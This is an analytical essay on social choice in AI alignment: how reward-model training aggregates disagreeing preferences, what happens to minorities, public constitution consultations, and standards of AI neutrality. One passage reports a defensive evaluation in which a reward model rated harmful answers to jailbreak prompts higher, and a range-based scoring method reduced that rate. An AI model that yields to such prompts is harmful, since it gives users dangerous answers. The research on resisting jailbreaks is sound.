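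The cause is the Borda count, which similarly elected a near-copy of the Saturday law. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a Bradley–Terry model pools the choices of people who disagree, it ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Red wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, because everyone prefers it to green and 40 per cent prefer it to blue. Blue wins 60 per cent and green 20 per cent. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026)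 treats the equivalence with the Borda count as established.

As in any Borda election, voters can gain by lying. If the three people who prefer blue pretend to like green better than red, blue comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who compare answers for a developer have the same incentive.

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often take a majority vote on each pair of answers and fit the reward model to the winners, instead of pooling the choices in this way. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat head to head. Blue then comes first. But the vote discards the size of the minority before training starts, so a majority of 51 per cent is treated the same as one of 99 per cent.

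### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' pooled preferences therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the grant may not find out how they could afford college.

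Suppose 20 per cent of users want the information, and the model is equally likely to include or omit it before training. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model would include it in a fifth of its answers. With a weight of 0.1, it would include it in about one answer in a million. Low-income students would be a persistent minority on every question where their needs differ from those of richer students.

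Counting intensity could help them, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on a data set in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

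This works when one of the two standards is harmlessness. The same method applied to groups of people would give a small group something like a veto over answers it strongly disliked, whether its reasons were good or bad.

### When everyone agrees and the scores don't

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice it has to score answers nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In 2024, Ge, Halpern and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting, and a broad family of similar methods, then fail two conditions:

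- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first condition and fails the second. Training's failure of the first is more surprising, since every standard voting rule passes it. Training fails because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, and most comparisons are between long and short answers. The weights that fit best overall may mainly reflect those comparisons. They can then rank two answers that differ only slightly in accuracy the wrong way round, even if everyone prefers the more accurate one.

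Ge and colleagues show that rules that count only majorities can satisfy the majority condition, but no such rule that uses a weighted sum can always respect unanimous preferences. They construct a more complicated rule that meets both conditions.

These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often real systems rank a unanimous favourite too low. Restricting reward models to weighted sums is also a simplification, though Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure of unanimity to richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, one of several 2026 papers on ways to fix these failures, describes an algorithm that violated both conditions less often than the usual method did on synthetic and real data.

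### Paraphrases on the ballot

A language model usually writes the answers that people compare, and it may write the same answer many times in different words. Suppose people compare three answers, x, y and z, and 60 per cent like x best, 40 per cent like x least, and 75 per cent prefer y to z. On average, x wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and y wins 57.5 per cent. If the model adds a paraphrase of z, x still wins 60 per cent, but y now wins 63 per cent and takes first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

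Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies in this way. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others on the list. If z and its paraphrase each count half, y's win rate returns to 57.5 per cent and x is first again. They tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the voters, by comparing a data set with added near-copies to one without. The near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

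Someone still has to define when two answers are alike. "Rest on the Sabbath" and "rest one day a week" may be worded similarly but mean very different things to a believer. The weighted method protects against repetition only as the chosen measure of similarity defines it, so whoever chooses the measure has some of the power that the town clerk had over the list.

### How much can pooling cost?

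Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well pooled training serves people on average. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, where β measures how reliably the choices follow the utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

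Some distortion is unavoidable. Take β = 5, and suppose a fifth of the people get a utility of 1 from answer *a* and 0 from every other answer. The rest get 0 from *a* and 0.1 from every other answer. In a comparison with any other answer, *a* wins about half the time, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority chooses it 38 per cent of the time. The comparisons therefore make all the answers look equally good, even though *a* has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but the comparisons can't fully reflect this because a person can't choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time.

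If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 for large β, or below about 2.5 for β = 5. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and at most 6.4 for β = 5. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in β. In one example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. The penalty keeps the trained model from switching to that answer, which leaves two others whose scores mainly reflect how they did against it. These are worst cases, and ordinary training may do far better.

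Collecting more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Maximal lotteries

Choosing answers by a maximal lottery achieves the best possible guarantee in this theoretical model. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers such that no other set would beat it on average in pairwise comparisons. If three people's preferences form a perfect cycle, each of the three answers gets a probability of one third. Developers can train a model towards such a lottery by Nash learning from human feedback, which compares the model's answers directly with another model's instead of scoring them first. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash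 learning stays at about β/2 even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because they respect majorities. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals, so it gets a probability of 1 whether or not green is on the list. But with two answers and no penalty, a maximal lottery is simply majority rule, and the 40 per cent never get their answer. It therefore does much less for a persistent minority than lottery voting does. Its guarantee for average utility is good, but one group can still do badly under it.

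### Different answers for different groups

The town could accommodate both groups by letting each shop choose its day, and a chatbot can likewise give different people different answers. Suppose half the users want only answer a and the other half want only answer b. A model that picks between a and b with the same probabilities for every user will satisfy people half the time on average, whatever those probabilities are. A model that knows which group each user belongs to can satisfy everyone.

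Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method for doing this with groups that developers name in advance. The groups may overlap, so a user can be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert and still get one set of probabilities. With enough comparisons, every named group gets the guarantee that Nash learning provides only for the whole population. Smaller groups require a larger total sample.

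The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results with ratings they had held back. For each of six groups, including the whole population, they compared what the group received with the best single mixture of coffees for that group. A distortion of 1 means that the group got the full value of this mixture, and 1.25 means that it got 80 per cent.

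| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group, coffee | Same, AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Training by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With the coffees, Nash learning raised the population's average rating compared with an untrained model that gave each option an equal chance. But several groups did worse, and the worst-served group would have been better off without training. In the second study, a language model posing as different kinds of people rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Giving each answer an equal chance did badly there, partly because two of the six were wrong.

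These are small, exploratory tests, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. The method also gives up anonymity, because swapping comparisons between members of different groups can change what each group receives. That seems acceptable when each person's answer concerns only that person. But the method requires a record of who belongs to which group, and people may not want to reveal their religion. It also gives no separate guarantee to a minority that nobody thought to name.

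## Would an even-handed vote make an AI's values neutral among its users?

Even if developers fixed every fault in the counting, the AI would still have values that some of its users share and others don't. This would be true even if near-copies of an answer didn't change the result, the scores matched the chosen voting rule exactly, and the rule treated all voters and all options alike.

Seth Baum thinks a perfect count would settle less than it seems to, because designers have to make three choices before they count anything. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he describes these as whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers who never hold a vote make these choices too. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work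 on aligning AI with human values often combines people's views implicitly.

### Three choices before the count

Seth Baum's main example is a self-driving car. It can drive faster, which suits its passengers, or slower, which saves energy and benefits almost everyone else. If the car learns its driving style from its passengers, nobody else's preferences count. Suppose passengers prefer speed by 60 to 40, while the public as a whole prefers saving energy by 70 to 30. Majority rule then picks speed if only passengers vote and saving energy if the whole public votes. It satisfies the neutrality axiom either way, because the axiom applies to whatever list of voters the designers supply.

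It is harder to decide how to count some other groups. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, future generations can't vote, and some philosophers would include animals or even AI systems. Developers already disagree about the moral status of AI. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI rejects AI welfare and legal personhood, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status.

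The way people's views are measured can also reverse a result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If designers give her a questionnaire, she votes for saving energy, and if they record her driving, she votes for speed. Either could be taken as her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. May's framework starts after measurement, when each person's view is already a 1, a 0 or a −1.

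The neutrality axiom limits how votes can be aggregated, since it excludes quota rules that favour a default. But it permits majority rule, dictatorship and, when restated in terms of probabilities, lottery voting. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, widen the choice further by listing methods that combine approvals, grades or probabilities instead of rankings. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on the law on people who must act in others' interests, including their duty of impartiality. That duty helps prevent open favouritism, but it doesn't decide between majority rule and a lottery, since they can both be defended as impartial.

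Baum warns that "one individual, one vote" can lead to a tyranny of the majority. But unequal influence can be worse. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Equal votes might have prevented this.

In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people could manipulate the values before they are counted, in the extreme case by using fertility policy or genocide to change who makes up society. An even-handed rule would then accurately reflect the views of the altered population.

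### A vote about the vote

Designers can't avoid these choices by putting them to a vote, because that vote also needs an electorate, a way of recording views and a rule for combining them. Baum points out that in the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Suppose a developer asks whether only Americans or people everywhere should decide how its AI behaves. If 60 per cent of Americans prefer an American vote and 80 per cent of everyone else prefer a worldwide one, Americans will choose the American vote and a worldwide electorate will choose the worldwide vote. Both votes can be even-handed, and a third vote to choose between them would again require deciding who can vote.

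Baum concludes that voting can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. He considers this a weak reason to pool people's values, and suggests that designers could instead build in an ethical theory. He acknowledges that this doesn't avoid the problem. A designer who wants the AI to maximize welfare still has to decide whether the welfare of future people, animals and AI systems counts.

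The regress shows that every procedure needs some justification other than a vote, but some starting points are still less arbitrary than others. An electorate that leaves out infants is easier to defend than one that leaves out most of the people the AI affects. The defence has to appeal to a principle, such as giving people a say in decisions that affect them, and the neutrality axiom doesn't supply one.

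### What consultations did with minority views

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried letting the public write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that developers use in training to judge the model's answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear. Participants cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each on average, so most of them voted on only a small part of the list.

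*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of rule by the majority, but the actual requirement was much stricter. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one with about 65 per cent of the people and the other with about 35 per cent. Each statement then received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

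Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. Here are four possible cases:

| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 75% | 100% | 84% | 0.75 | Yes |
| 95% | 52% | 80% | 0.49 | No |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | No |

A statement can fail even with a majority in both groups. The rule works like a high quota, with leaving the statement out as the default, and it breaks the neutrality axiom. In the last row, if everyone reversed their vote, agreement would fall to 40 per cent in both groups and the statement would fail again. The rule is still anonymous in the sense that two participants could exchange all their votes without changing the result, because the groups come from the ballots and not from where people live.

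The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one, which had 95. They wanted training to go smoothly and to be able to compare the two. They did not derive the cut-off from a theory of fairness. After they merged similar ideas, the public constitution had 75 principles.

The statements that failed to win over both groups included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Although dropping both looks even-handed, the chatbot will still have to answer users who ask about cases in which liberty and the common good conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, so whatever it had learned elsewhere became the default.

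Smaller minorities had less protection. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 people reject a statement that everyone else accepts, and all 40 belong to a smaller group of 350. Agreement in their group is still 89 per cent, and the statement passes with a score of 0.89. The method guards against one large group overruling another, but the Saturday-keepers in a big country might never form a group of their own.

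OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a different kind of consultation two years later. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

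OpenAI worked only with preferences that participants broadly shared, turned some into proposed changes to its Model Spec, and let an internal review, rather than a vote count, decide which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants supported two changes that OpenAI didn't make, one on tailored political content and one on erotica. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks such as mass political persuasion. It left disagreements among participants to future research, so a view that only some of them held had little chance of changing the Model Spec.

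More recent documents rely on experts. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a Californian judge and a Vatican official. Harvard Gazette reports that one reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company openly accepts that its constitution is not one "flowing from the governed".

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and public petitions with 100,000 signatures. The members would train for three months and then serve for two years. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three constitutions. Choosing three leaves room for more than one set of values, but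 if the council filled each place by majority vote, the same 51 members could pick all of them.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore suggests a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments, though its subject would be how fast AI should advance. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that citizens' assemblies demand a lot of their members' time, so groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate them. Policymakers also have to act on what they hear, and *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares government consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI.

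### Whose values should a shared AI have?

The simplest way to choose an AI's values is to give each person one vote and let the majority set one standard for everyone. An AI needs some default behaviour, and if its programmers alone choose it, they give themselves more say than anyone else. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". A majority standard also gives the largest number of people what they voted for. People may also disagree less than feared. For the median statement in Anthropic's experiment, the shares of votes for and against differed by 75 percentage points.

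The content of the statements makes that gap less reassuring. Almost anyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, or as unbiased as possible, and still object to what it says about their religion. OpenAI's participants judged actual answers, and their disagreements were concentrated on contentious subjects. A majoritarian can reasonably reply that basic rights should limit what the majority may decide, but then those rights, rather than the vote, protect the minority.

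The philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for standards that every group could accept. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he doubts that voting methods can settle the deeper questions about standing, measurement and aggregation. According to Huang and colleagues, he proposes that developers look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike the result could then accept it without giving up their beliefs, which is very close to what liberals want from a neutral state.

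Groups may accept a principle only while it stays vague. People who keep the Sabbath on Saturday and people who keep it on Sunday could both accept that an AI should respect religious observance, and then disagree about whether an AI that plans staff rotas should keep Saturdays free. Gabriel's defenders can say that even vague principles rule out a great deal, such as bullying and fraud, and that an AI doesn't need a single answer to everything else. But it does need one for the rota, and choosing it by a fair process makes the procedure neutral without guaranteeing that the AI treats both groups neutrally.

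Bargaining would let groups trade what they care about less for what they care about more. Suppose 60 per cent of users care most about how an AI discusses politics, and the other 40 per cent about how it handles religion. Under majority rule, the 60 per cent get their way on both. If they bargained, each group could get its way on the subject it cares about more. But as with vote trading, a majority that can win alone has no reason to bargain, so somebody has to require it to. The outcome also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the AI then stays as it is, a group that likes its present behaviour can hold out for more. Baum adds that people often hold "sacred" values that they refuse to trade.

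Proportional shares need no negotiation. The AI would give each answer at a rate proportional to its support, as in lottery voting. This shuts no group out, but because the AI picks answers without regard to who is asking, fewer users get the one they want than under a majority standard. Shares make more sense for things that users experience together, such as a newspaper's front page with stories selected by an AI, because readers would see a mixture.

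Letting the AI behave differently for different users avoids this waste. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and mentions future work on several defaults that reflect different value systems. Varying the AI's behaviour by user is the most convincing of the five answers for a question that mainly concerns the user. A Saturday-keeper who asks for help planning her week doesn't need the majority's permission to keep Saturday free, just as she wouldn't need it under "each shop chooses".

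Letting each user adapt an AI works less well when its answers affect other people. If a self-driving car adapts to each passenger, everyone else still has to live with the pollution. Developers therefore set limits on what users may change. Those limits are the same for everyone, so a minority can still end up with limits it opposes, but it loses less than it would if the AI's whole behaviour were decided that way.

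### What developers and governments call neutral

Official definitions of neutrality mostly concern how an AI answers, with little about whether anybody voted. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promises freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the same version forbids businesses that build on OpenAI's models from presenting the AI as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers were not to deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or could readily see them.

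Researchers have proposed further standards. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Two of them appear at the bottom of this table:

| Standard | Closest version of liberal neutrality | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum (OpenAI) | Treatment | A slant in answers to users who state no opinion |
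| No hidden agenda behind a claim to be neutral (OpenAI) | Aim | Bias that nobody intended |
| No deliberate partisan judgements (US order) | Aim | Bias that comes from the training text |
| The same answer whoever asks (Fisher and colleagues) | Treatment, if the answer suits all groups equally | One group's assumptions, applied to everyone |
| All reasonable viewpoints in every answer (Fisher and colleagues) | Treatment | Viewpoints that somebody has judged unreasonable |

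None of these standards requires neutrality of effect, which would mean checking whether the AI leaves each way of life equally successful.

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI can be completely neutral. Every answer to a political question takes some position, even if it is a moderate one, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can reliably observe a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer. Models also learn from biased text and biased human judgements. And because a model's answers vary at random, it could be neutral on average but biased in a particular conversation.

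These arguments seriously weaken the case for neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect as standards that anyone could check, but they do less to weaken the case for neutrality of treatment. Suppose one user wants help with a speech for Sunday closing and another with a speech for free choice. The AI can help both equally well without holding a view halfway between them. We could test whether it does by giving it pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take, then comparing the quality of the help.

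The paired requests swap the two sides, as May's reversal does. But May's reversal concerns which option would have won if people had voted differently, while the paired requests show how the AI serves two people who actually disagree, so they are much better evidence of liberal neutrality. An AI could fail this test even if its values came from a perfectly even-handed vote, and it could pass after being trained on one person's preferences.

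Refusing all political questions would also pass the test, but Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. The model that Anthropic trained on the public constitution declined to give political opinions more often than the comparison model did, so its answers on an opinion survey resembled those of every political group less, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Yet when somebody asked whether the moon landing was fake, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the comparison model declined to take a view. Liberal neutrality applies to conceptions of the good and doesn't require an AI to treat a false factual claim as an open question, even though someone who believes the landing was faked might call the answer biased.

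### Outvoted users and outvoted citizens

The Saturday-keepers have to obey the town's closing law or move away, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's values can switch to another, so losing the vote seems less serious. Fisher and colleagues call one version of this idea "neutrality through diversity", in which each system may lean one way as long as all the systems' answers together vary enough.

Being able to switch to another AI protects users only if the alternatives are about as good and have different values. If every developer trains towards the same majority's preferences, switching changes little. Many people also use whichever system their employer or school has chosen. Frazier expects large firms and non-profits to prefer models that meet his council's standard, even though developers could still offer others. Nor does switching protect people who never chose an AI, such as a pedestrian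 in front of a self-driving car or a job applicant whose letter an AI reads.

Citizens can campaign and vote again at the next election, whereas most chatbot users never had a vote. Each consultation involved about 1,000 people, OpenAI kept the final decision for itself, and users cannot vote out the people who made it. Frazier's council would at least reconsider the constitutions every two years.

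Another vote is worth little to a persistent minority if the same people win again, so being able to leave may matter more than being able to vote. Someone who keeps Saturday as her sabbath is better off with several good assistants to choose from than under the town's closing law. But if her employer requires one assistant, and it keeps scheduling her to work Saturdays because most users prefer Sundays off, she can neither vote on that policy nor switch to another assistant.
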